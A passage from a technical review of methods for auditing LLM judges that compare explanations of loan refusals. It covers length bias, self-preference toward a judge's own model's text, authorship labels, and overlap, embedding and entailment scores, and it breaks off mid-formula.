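| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A and B, filler added to B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A and B, filler added to both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
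| A and B, job changes added to B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| A and C, filler added to one or both | No | No | No | 0 |
| A and C, job changes added to both | No | No | No | 0.5 |

Filler should not change any answer. The job changes should alter the answer to the first question for A and B, and the score for both pairs. If a judge ignores both the filler and the job changes, it passes the test for length bias but does not detect added reasons.

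When adding filler to both explanations, the auditor should try the same sentence in each, then a different sentence in each. If the judge matches A with C only when the sentence is shared, it is responding to common wording. When adding filler to only one explanation, the auditor should put it at the start in some pairs and at the end in others, because some models in the similarity experiment gave more weight to differences near the start.

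As with changes of wording or order, the auditor needs to subtract the share of verdicts that change when the judge rereads the same prompt. The auditor also needs to count verdicts on matching and differing pairs separately, because filler could lower both the true positive and the true negative rate without changing the overall agreement rate.

For longer filler, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) provides a prompt for having a model add relevant but redundant sentences without changing the style. For A, the model might add "In other words, she owes too much for what she earns." A judge that splits explanations into reasons could count this as a second reason, which would lower the score for A and its padded version from 1 to 0.67, the same as for A and D. Merging duplicate reasons within each explanation prevents this.

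*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that such rewriting may also change an answer's fluency or style. Adding whole sentences without changing the original text reduces that risk. A person should still check the filler, because a phrase like "in view of her overall position" adds a vague reason.

The padded pairs should keep the labels of the original pairs, since the reasons haven't changed. If people labelled them again, the filler could bias their labels too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people's ratings of how similar two responses were depended mainly on meaning, but form had a separate effect. If people and the judge both reacted to the filler, their agreement would hide the judge's bias.

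## Does a judge treat explanations by its own model differently?

A judge that chooses between answers shows self-preference if it picks those by its own model, or by a related one, more often than their quality justifies. A judge that rates whether two explanations give the same reasons might instead find matches that aren't there or miss real ones, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

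A model acting as judge may have written both of the explanations it compares, one of them, or neither. It wrote both if an auditor has a model explain a loan refusal ten times and uses the same model to compare the explanations. It wrote one if the auditor compares explanations by two models and uses one of those models as the judge. It wrote neither if a third model is the judge.

Two explanations by the same model tend to resemble each other, whoever judges them. So if a judge makes many false matches between its own model's explanations, the cause may be this resemblance rather than self-preference. The fair comparison is with pairs in which one other model wrote both explanations.

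### How authorship could change an agreement rating

Suppose the model acting as judge also wrote explanations A and C, and both begin "The application was refused because". The judge might mistake the shared style for a shared reason, even though A cites debts and C cites savings.

A judge might also read familiar text charitably. Explanation V, "The overall financial profile was weak", names no factor. If the judge's model wrote V, the judge might assume V means the reason it would have given, such as high debts, and match V with A.

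The third possible error is to mark an explanation down for unfamiliar phrasing. If the judge's model wrote A and another model wrote B, the judge might miss that repayments of 55% of her earnings and debts too high for her income are the same reason.

| Possible error | Judge's model wrote | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared style taken for shared reasons | Both | More false matches, such as A and C |
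| Gaps in familiar text filled in | One or both | More false matches, such as A and V |
| Unfamiliar phrasing marked down | One or neither | More missed matches, such as A and B |

These are all hypotheses. The studies below tested how judges assess a text's quality, not how they decide whether two texts give the same reasons. Queen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gained matches in CGBench by copying the curators' style, but this is also untested. Familiarity could even make a judge more accurate on its own model's explanations, if the judge understands their phrasing better.

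### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge may choose its own model's answer because that answer really is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allow for this by comparing the judge's choices with "gold" judgments, which they form by combining the verdicts of three other models. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer is, b is the judge's bias towards it, E is the average over all prompts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference into a probability. In practice, the score is the share of comparisons that the judge's own model wins according to the judge, minus the share it wins according to the gold judgments. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a limit on the answers' length reduced length bias.

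Without gold judgments, a judge can appear to favour its own answers when it doesn't. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, whereas Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. But Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time under the gold judgments, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 percentage points.

Small models scored much higher than large ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4 when each judged their answers to the same general instructions. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7, and the 14B version scored 2.1.

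The gold judgments also contain errors. On 100 prompts, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43). The overall win rates were closer (66% and 63%) because many of the disagreements cancelled out. A score of two or three points therefore doesn't mean much, but these errors can hardly explain a score of 41.7.

The score also shrinks when one model is much better than the other. With b = 0.5, it is 12 points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only four if δ = 2. When a judge's own answers already deserve to win nearly every comparison, bias can add few wins.

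Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings as the reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 answers, and then served as judges. They rated single answers on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people rated the same answers. Leaving out a term for differences between the six qualities, the regression is

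judge's score = a_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ_f × family + error.

The term a_j measures how lenient judge j is with all answers, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow people's. "Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the self-preference. "Family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. In one illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score an answer at 0.5, the judge scores it at 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if its own model did.

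Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings justified. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers by other models in their families. Most effects were small, but the models' average scores were so close that even a bias of 0.02 could change their ranking. The main results held when the researchers controlled for length, and when they replaced the human ratings with other models' ratings.

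If a judge's scores differ from people's in a way that happens to favour its own answers, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. For example, if a judge scores bulleted lists higher than people do, and its own answers contain many of them, γ will be positive even if the judge scores everyone's lists just as highly. The same could happen with agreement ratings if a judge gives higher ratings than people do to a kind of phrasing that its own model often uses.

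Because of the family effect, an auditor who uses one Claude model to compare another Claude model's explanations does not have an outside judge, even though the judge wrote neither explanation.

To control for quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two models score answers to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale and compared only answers whose scores differed by 0.25 points or less. They counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 22.9 points against its own answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine were biased against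 them, and three had a bias close to zero.

The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues claim that it does. The baseline, as defined, includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer designated once. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's choice stays the same when the answers are swapped, whatever styles the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but a judge that prefers lists and writes lists would still appear to favour itself.

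### Telling the judge who wrote a text

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated the selections on seven-point scales for qualities such as originality and coherence. A classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. An explanation's choice of reasons might also reveal which model wrote it, even if its wording doesn't.

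Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores when they didn't know who had made them, but some of those selections also scored well with the other judges. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two judges included, it was 0.18. But a further analysis of all ten, which let the effect vary between judges, also found no significant overall self-preference.

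This fits with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which, according to Chae and colleagues, attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard items. On a set of maths problems, the paper's correction lowered measured self-preference from 46.6% to 8.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement judges could show the same pattern. If a model writes vague explanations, every judge, including that model, may make more errors on them.

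Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whoever had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered those of selections labelled as another model's.

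The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The direction of the effect depended on the question, so these results don't show whether a label would raise or lower an agreement rating. A judge might be more likely to find the same reasons in two explanations if told that it wrote both, and less likely if they are labelled with the names of two different models.

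An auditor can test whether a judge treats explanations by its own model differently by having it rate the same pairs with no labels, with both texts labelled as its own, with both labelled as another model's, and with one of each. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the ratings larger than the variation between runs of an identical prompt must come from the labels.

Removing names from headings and file names takes almost no work, so it makes sense even without this test. The auditor should also have the model compare explanations in a new conversation, because the conversation where it wrote them shows that they are its own. Chae and colleagues leave open whether hiding authorship reliably removes the bias.

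### Removing other clues to authorship

A judge may still recognise its own text without a label. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, "attractive" or humorous. The attractive style reduced the DBG score, a measure of self-preference, from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 8.4 to 5.9. Some self-preference remained, perhaps because the answers still differed in content.

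*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that prefer their own wrong answer to another model's correct one. Changing superficial features such as word choice reduced this error. But judges could still identify their own answers when the two texts expressed different opinions, and the paper concludes that such changes cannot eliminate self-preference. A judge could likewise still recognize its own explanation by the reasons it gives, which the auditor has to leave intact.

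Another option is to change the judge's task. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had shown a strong bias. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

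Matching atomic reasons also breaks one broad judgment into smaller ones, which might likewise reduce the influence of overall style. Nobody has tested whether it reduces self-preference. It would do little to stop a judge from reading "weak financial profile" as "high debts", since that error can occur within a single reason.

### A study with little sign of self-preference

Arunkumar's study of denied requests provides some evidence that authorship may not matter much when judges assess explanations. GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B each rated 2,800 explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations came from 20 models, including the three judges. The judges answered the questions about truth and about whether acting on the reasons would work, and also rated each explanation's overall quality.

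Arunkumar's measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a working explanation gets a higher rating than a failing one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two working explanations get ratings of 5 and 3, and two failing ones get 4 and 2. The working explanation is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the judge added a point to every rating, the AUROC would stay the same. If it added two points only to the failing explanation rated 4, because its own model wrote it, the AUROC would fall to 0.50.

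When Arunkumar left out each judge's own explanations, no AUROC changed by more than 0.005. The change would probably have been bigger if the judges had strongly favoured their own failing explanations.

However, each judge wrote only 140 of the explanations it rated, or 5%. Going by the models' overall success rates, these appear in only 8% or 9% of the comparisons behind each AUROC. The AUROC on those comparisons could differ from the AUROC on the rest by nearly 0.06 and change the overall AUROC by only 0.005. Each judge also had few failures of its own to overrate, probably about 11 for GPT-6 Luna and four for Gemma-4-31B. Explanations by related models, including four other Qwen models, stayed in the set.

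The judges also rated single explanations rather than pairs, so they couldn't make a false match. The result is still a reason not to choose a judge only for its independence. Qwen3.8-27B, the weak judge, scored 0.67 on whether acting on an explanation would work, compared with 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna. Replacing Luna with Qwen to avoid self-preference would have lowered accuracy far more than Luna's authorship appears to have.

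### A crossed test for agreement ratings

A study of how authorship affects agreement ratings should have several models explain the same decisions and several judges rate every pair of explanations. People should label each pair as giving the same or different reasons, without knowing which model wrote each explanation. The main measure is the false-match rate, which is the share of pairs people labeled different that a judge rates as the same.

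Take three unrelated models, P, Q and R. P and Q act as judges, and the pairs come from P and R. The false-match rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Judge | Both explanations by P | Both explanations by R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Q | 22% | 12% | 10 points |

P makes twice as many false matches on its own explanations as on R's, a difference of 15 points. Q also makes more false matches on P's explanations than on R's, by 10 points, so we can attribute the remaining 5 points to P judging its own text. Comparing the two judges only on P's explanations would give 8 points, but P is also 3 points more lenient than Q on R's explanations.

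The arrangement in which the judge's model wrote one explanation needs pairs of mixed authorship. A regression like the one in *Play Favorites* can handle all three arrangements together. For the pairs that people call different, it could be

log[p / (1 − p)] = a_j + d_i + γ₁ × one + γ₂ × both,

where p is the probability that judge j calls pair i the same, a_j is the judge's leniency and d_i is how easily the pair misleads judges in general. "One" is 1 if the judge's model wrote exactly one of the explanations, and "both" is 1 if it wrote both. A positive γ₂ means that judges make more false matches between their own explanations than the pairs' difficulty would predict. Terms for related models could be added in the same way.

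Fitting the same regression to the pairs that people say give the same reasons would test for the other kind of error, where a judge calls matching explanations different. If judges penalize unfamiliar phrasing, they should make this error more often when they wrote only one of the explanations than when they wrote both.

The test needs many pairs with different reasons. If the four rates in the table are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the five-point effect is about 11 points either way with 200 such pairs from each author, and about five points with 1,000. The margins may be smaller because both judges read the same pairs, but a small study can still only rule out large effects.

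It would also help to test whether judges recognise their own text by asking them to guess the author. That question should go in a separate call, because one question can influence the answer to the next. Arunkumar found that GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings predicted success better when it had first rated whether the advice would work than when it rated quality alone (0.94 against 0.89).

In a second version of the test, another model first rewrites every explanation in one neutral style. If γ₂ falls towards zero, style probably caused much of the original effect. If it doesn't, the cause may be the choice of reasons or the way the judge interprets them. The rewriting model should not be related to any judge, or that judge will read every text in a familiar style. Chen and colleagues similarly dropped DeepSeek-V3 from their gold judges when it rewrote the answers.

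Rewriting can change the reasons. A model might turn V into "Her debts were too high", which adds a reason, or turn both A and C into "Her finances did not meet our requirements", which removes the difference between them. Chen and colleagues checked their rewrites by plotting embeddings of one model's answers before and after rewriting, and found that the two sets largely overlapped. That doesn't show that each answer kept its meaning, and an embedding may barely change when "debts" is replaced with "savings".

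People should therefore compare each rewritten explanation with its original and relabel the rewritten pairs. If a pair's label changes, they should leave that pair out of both versions of the test, because it can't show whether style affects the judge. The number of pairs left out is worth reporting because it indicates how often neutral rewriting would change the reasons in a real audit.

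## How do judges' ratings compare with overlap, embedding and entailment scores?

Since order, length and authorship may affect a judge's rating, an auditor might prefer to compare explanations with a fixed calculation. An overlap score counts the words or characters that two texts share. Embedding similarity compares the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model assigns to the texts. An entailment score is a classifier's probability that one text follows from the other. These scores are usually cheaper than a judge and easier to reproduce, but any of them can be wrong for texts as short as the loan explanations.

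### Counting shared words

If explanations X and Y have n words in common, and |X| and |Y| are their lengths in words, then

recall = n / |X|, precision = n / |Y|, and F1 = 2n / (|X| + |Y|).

A (debts too high) and C (savings too low) have 14 words each and share 12, so their F1 is 24/28, or 0.86. B, which cites the 55%, has 17 words and shares only "her" with A, so the F1 for A and B is 2/31, or 0.06. Any cut-off low enough to accept A and B as a match would therefore also accept A and C.

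Researchers often remove common words such as "the" and "her" before counting. A and C then share four of their six remaining words, and A and B share none.

A negation or a changed figure also barely lowers the score. "The application was not refused because the applicant's debts are too high for her income" contradicts A's reason, but its F1 with A is 0.97. Changing 55% to 15% in B gives an F1 of 0.94.

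Another overlap score, ROUGE-L, counts only shared words that come in the same order, which makes no difference for A and C. chrF++ also counts shared runs of characters, so "repay" and "repayments" partly match, but "debts" and "repayments" still have almost nothing in common.

### Comparing vectors

An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y,

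cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since the model learns from how people use words, it can relate "repayments" to "debts", which an overlap score can't. But "savings" is related to "debts" as well, and A and C are plainly about the same topic. Their cosine will probably be high too.

BERTScore uses a vector for each word instead of one for the whole text. It finds the closest match in Y for every word in X and averages the results:

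recall = (1/|X|) Σ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the words i in X.

Precision is the same calculation starting from Y, and F1 combines precision and recall. Suppose the 12 words that A and C share have an average similarity of 0.95, "debts" and "savings" have a similarity of 0.70, and "high" and "low" have a similarity of 0.80. Recall is then (12 × 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.80)/14, or 0.92. The two words that distinguish the reasons count for only a seventh of the average.

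Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, treat a high cosine similarity as a sign of strong agreement between explanations. They compared a human rater's reasons for the scores of 30 student essays with seven models' reasons. The explanations were generally less alike when the model and the rater gave the same score, contrary to what one might expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average cosine similarity with the rater was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point. GPT-3.5's averages were 0.46 and 0.54.

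Two raters can see the same faults in an essay and penalise them differently, so that isn't necessarily an error. The groups of essays were also small. Still, the result means the cosine can't be used to measure agreement on the verdict, and nobody checked whether it tracked agreement on the reasons.

The preparation of the texts may have hidden some differences. Hua and colleagues removed common words using the Natural Language Toolkit's standard list, which includes "not", so "Did not follow the instructions" becomes "follow instructions" before the model computes a vector.

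### Testing whether one text follows from the other

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A two-way entailment test requires each text to follow from the other. It correctly rejects A and C, because high debts don't imply low savings or the reverse. But it also rejects A and B, because A doesn't imply that her repayments take up 55% of what she earns, even though B implies that her debts are too high for her income.

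The table shows how a careful reader would apply the tests while ignoring the words about the refusal itself. V is the vague explanation, "The overall financial profile was weak."

| Pair | Same reasons? | Word F1 | Follows both ways? | Follows at least one way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.06 | No | Yes, A from B |
| A and C | No | 0.86 | No | No |
| A and D | D adds one | 0.45 | No | Yes, A from D |
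| A and V | V names none | 0.20 | No | Yes, V from A |

A rule that accepts a pair if either text follows from the other gives the right answer for A and B and for A and C. It also accepts A and D, which is right only if covering A's reason is enough. The last row is a bigger problem, because V follows from both A and C.

In practice, it is important to set aside the words about the lender's refusal, because B never mentions it and a strict classifier could find that A doesn't follow from B either. Applying the test to atomic reasons avoids this problem.

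Two-way entailment became popular as a way to group a model's answers by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced it for a measure called semantic entropy. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that entail each other, and computes

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), summed over the groups,

where p(g) is the total probability of the answers in group g. H is 0 if every answer has the same meaning and grows as the meanings spread out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this kind of measure to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers.

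The grouping has a large effect on the result. Suppose a model gives ten explanations, each with a probability of 0.1, and nine cite the debts while one cites the savings. Sorting them correctly into two groups gives an H of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). But if each of the nine mentions a different detail, two-way entailment may put all ten in separate groups. H is then 2.30, the highest possible value for ten texts, even though nine of them give the same reason. Short factual answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" rarely cause this problem because they have little room for extra detail.

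Two-way entailment can still wrongly reject slightly longer answers, though. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two responses both correctly describe what happens when ice is heated, but two-way entailment rejects them because they order the information differently. The paper proposes using the average cosine similarity of all pairs of responses instead. For explanations, this would replace wrong rejections with wrong acceptances, since cosine similarity is likely to accept A and C as a match.

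A prompted model can also do the entailment step. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a prompted model, a trained classifier and a method that groups embeddings, using one person's groupings of answers as the standard. Each method got six scores, from three measures on two sets of questions. The classifier scored highest on three, the prompted model on two and the embedding method on one, and all the scores were between 0.60 and 0.89. So a prompted model isn't clearly better at grouping answers when it applies the same two-way entailment test. It may have an advantage with explanations, because the prompt can set a different test, such as one that ignores extra detail about the same reason.

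### Judges' explanations compared with people's

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, applied overlap, embedding and entailment scores to explanations. Their dataset has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria, including relevance and safety, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve models then did the same. The researchers compared each model's explanation with the human one for the same pair and criterion, using fixed calculations rather than another judge.

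They compared the texts with chrF++ and with the cosine of vectors from LaBSE, an embedding model that covers many languages. They also used an entailment classifier to compute

support = (1/n) Σ P(the judge's sentence i follows from the human explanation)

coverage = (1/m) Σ P(the human's sentence j follows from the judge's explanation),

where n and m are the numbers of sentences in the judge's and the human's explanations. A contradiction score replaces the probability in the first formula with the probability that the judge's sentence contradicts the human explanation.

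Support works like precision and coverage like recall, but with sentences in place of atomic reasons. Both scores therefore depend on punctuation. If A were the human explanation and D the judge's, an ideal classifier would give D a coverage of 1. D's support would be 0, because D is a single sentence and its point about job changes isn't in A. If D's comma were a full stop, its support would be 0.5.

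People and judges who choose different answers presumably have different reasons more often than those who agree. A good measure of shared reasons should therefore give lower scores when the verdicts differ. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for calls in which the judge assessed all five criteria together.

| Score | Same verdict | Different verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 26.6 | 25.0 | −6% |
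| LaBSE cosine | 62.3 | 54.4 | −13% |
| Coverage | 35.9 | 21.0 | −42% |
| Support | 32.1 | 10.4 | −68% |
| Contradiction | 7.1 | 12.9 | +82% |

The entailment scores change far more than the overlap and embedding scores. But many explanations also state the verdict, in sentences like "Response B is better", and these may cause some of the fall in support. Removing those sentences and recomputing the scores would separate their effect from that of the reasons.

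Even when the verdicts match, coverage is only 36. Mikhailov and colleagues note that there are many valid ways to justify a preference and that the human explanations may leave some out. Only one person labelled each comparison, so we don't know how well two people's explanations would cover each other. The researchers also didn't check support, contradiction or coverage against human ratings, so it is hard to know what a score of 36 means.

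Length affects the entailment scores much as it affects matching. When the judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, their explanations were about twice as long (65 words instead of 33). Average support fell from 22.5 to 12.7, and coverage rose slightly, from 29.4 to 31.1.

The scores also rank the judges differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest LaBSE similarity to the human explanations and the highest contradiction score. On the published averages, the rank correlation between chrF++ and coverage is only about 0.45, although both compare the same pairs of texts. The correlation between LaBSE and coverage is about 0.6.

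### Comparing an explanation with a verdict

Mikhailov and colleagues also report two scores that compare an explanation with a verdict. The classifier tests whether the explanation implies that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are equally good, and takes the most probable as the implied verdict. Self-consistency is how often this matches the judge's own verdict, and human-label agreement is how often it matches the person's. Neither score can show whether two explanations give the same reasons. For example, A and C both imply a refusal, so this kind of test would treat them alike.

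The paper reports a weak rank correlation of 0.24 between chrF++ and self-consistency. A judge's self-consistency doesn't depend on what the human wrote, so there is little reason to expect it to rise with chrF++, and the weak correlation can't show that overlap scores are poor measures of reasons. The figure is also based on only 12 judges, and GPT-5 strongly affects it because it had the lowest chrF++ and the second-highest self-consistency. Without GPT-5, the correlation on the published averages is about 0.53.

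Human-label agreement and coverage correlate much more strongly, at 0.83. This is less surprising, because both depend on the person's judgment and coverage is higher when the judge and the person reach the same verdict.

The study's human check also concerns verdicts. Annotators read 390 of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the two answers, and judged which answer each explanation favoured. They agreed with the classifier on 72% (kappa 0.58). 
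In comparison, 135 explanations were each read by two annotators, who agreed with each other on 92% (kappa 0.88), so people did the task much more reliably than the classifier.

Some of the classifier's errors depended on which model wrote the explanation. It agreed with the annotators on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, although there were only 24 to 39 explanations per judge. The classifier also rated judges as more self-consistent when their verdicts matched the human label than when they didn't (79% against 70%), but the annotators found no such difference (85% against 87%). An auditor who compares models with an entailment score could therefore mistake differences in the classifier's accuracy for differences in the models' explanations.

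The classifier was so unreliable in Yoruba that the researchers left the language out of their averages. It classified all 57 human explanations that said neither answer contained anything harmful as favouring the first answer, and did the same with all 13 that called the second answer the best in every respect.

A prompted model may do better on this kind of question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, studied models that decide whether an image is persuasive and explain why. Three people labelled whether each decision followed from its explanation. The researchers tested GPT-5, two Qwen3 models and an entailment classifier against the majority label. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 99.6%.

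This task compared an explanation with a decision, not with another explanation. It was also easy, since the three people agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.996). When Lee and colleagues asked the same judge, GPT-5, whether an explanation fitted what was in the image, its kappa with people was only 0.145, little better than chance. Clearer instructions, five worked examples and a switch to GPT-6 Astra raised that to 0.418. GPT-5's 99.6% on the easier task therefore doesn't show how well it would judge whether two explanations give the same reasons.

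### Four ways to compare the same explanations

*Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Wang (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology, applied embeddings, a manual codebook, a survey and a judge to explanations from one experiment. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each explained 20 pieces of Python code and 20 software requirements, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed one, for a total of 240 explanations. For the requirements, the models had to explain why a given label was right, such as "functional" for something the software must do, which is closer to explaining a loan refusal than describing code is.

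The cosine similarity between two models' explanations of the same item ranged from 0.609 to about 0.95, with most averages between 0.85 and 0.92. The averages in the essay study were closer to 0.5 or 0.6. The two studies used different embedding models, texts and preparation, so a cut-off chosen for one would not suit the other.

For the codebook, the two researchers labelled the structure of 120 of the explanations by whether they stated the conclusion first, referred to the specific input, and contrasted the answer with an alternative. For the survey, they chose 12 pairs with low cosine similarity. Ten people and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 (very different) to 5 (almost identical).

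The measures diverge most clearly on the requirements:

| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.894 | 0.850 |
| Explanations that contrast the two labels | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| People's average similarity rating | 3.53 | 3.67 |
| Judge's average similarity rating | 4.33 | 4.33 |

With the detailed prompt, the explanations had lower cosine similarity but were more uniform in structure. People rated them as slightly more similar, and the judge's average rating didn't change. Andersson and Wang suggest that the prompt's definitions and example gave the explanations a shared framing, which readers noticed even though the content varied more. The example used the phrase "rather than", which may also be why every explanation drew a contrast.

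This comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The cosines are averages over 60 pairs per prompt, while the survey and the judge covered only three, all chosen because their cosines were low. The difference between 3.53 and 3.67 is also small compared with the spread between raters. Asking people to rate a random sample of pairs would show whether human ratings and cosines move in opposite directions.

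For code, the researchers gave every explanation they labelled the same structural labels: it stated its conclusion first, referred to the input and drew no contrast. Yet with the detailed prompt, the cosine similarity between Claude and Gemini was significantly lower than between either of them and GPT-4.1. A structural codebook can't separate A from C, because both state the refusal and then name a factor. A codebook could show whether two explanations give the same reasons only if its categories were reasons, such as debts and savings.

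The judge's similarity rating was higher than people's average for all 12 pairs, by about 0.7 points overall. It rated ten pairs 4 and the other two 5. People also found those two the most similar, which hints that the judge could order the pairs correctly even though its ratings were too high. But it gave a 4 both to a pair that people rated 3.0 and to one that they rated 3.6. The judge rated the six pairs for each task in one conversation, so its earlier ratings may have influenced the later ones.

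The survey also collected preferences between pairs of explanations on six qualities, such as clarity and completeness. The judge agreed with the majority of people in 19 of 36 comparisons for the code and 28 of 36 for the requirements. On the clarity of the code explanations, it always answered "about the same", while people favoured one explanation in every pair.

None of the four measures tested whether the explanations gave the same reasons. People may rate two texts as similar because of their tone, structure or topic, and the survey question allowed for all of these. The experiment therefore can't show which measure best detects shared reasons, though it does show that the measures aren't interchangeable.

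### What each method is good for

Mohta, de Silva and colleagues report in *ReScorer* that rating a million reasons in 2024 cost about $2,000 with a prompted model and $225 with ROSCOE, a set of 14 scores based mainly on embeddings and entailment. At those prices, comparing ten explanations for each of 1,000 decisions, or 45,000 pairs, would cost about $90 with a judge and $10 with ROSCOE. These prices are only a rough guide because they come from rating single reasons with older models, but they suggest that cost is a good reason to avoid a judge only when there are millions of pairs.

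Embeddings also need fewer model runs than two-way entailment. They take one run per explanation, 10,000 in this case, and computing the cosines afterwards takes almost no time. Two-way entailment takes two runs per pair, or 90,000.

Overlap scores are the easiest to repeat, since anyone with the texts and the formula gets the same number. Embedding and entailment scores are nearly as repeatable if the auditor keeps a copy of the model. A judge that runs on a company's servers can change its answer between calls, and the company can update or withdraw the judge. Overlap F1 and cosine also stay the same when the two explanations are swapped, so they have no position bias. But repeatability doesn't solve the problem with A and C, which score 0.86 every time.

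Entailment scores are the best designed for handling negation and numbers, because they treat contradiction as a separate outcome. An entailment classifier can in principle flag "55%" against "15%", or debts described as "too high" against debts described as "modest". A contradiction score won't catch C, which names a different reason without contradicting A. Judges can give a negation too little weight, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the long documents that Aksoy and colleagues tested.

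Long texts cause trouble for every method. Adding the same 50 words of standard text to both A and C would raise their F1 from 0.86 to 0.97. An embedding has to represent the whole text in one vector, and the model may not process all of it. By default, the embedding model in the Chalmers experiment cuts off anything after 384 tokens (somewhat fewer than 384 words). Entailment classifiers are trained mostly on single sentences, which is one reason to score long explanations sentence by sentence.

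An auditor can combine the methods. A simple text comparison finds identical explanations, so they need no judge. A contradiction score can pick out pairs for a person to read. The cosine can help find unusual explanations in a large collection, but people found the low-cosine pairs in the Chalmers experiment fairly similar, so many of the explanations it flags may not be unusual. The judge is most useful for pairs like A and B, which give the same reason in different words and with different amounts of detail.

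With enough labelled pairs, one can also let the data decide how much each score should count:

log[p / (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁ × overlap + w₂ × cosine + w₃ × forward entailment + w₄ × backward entailment,

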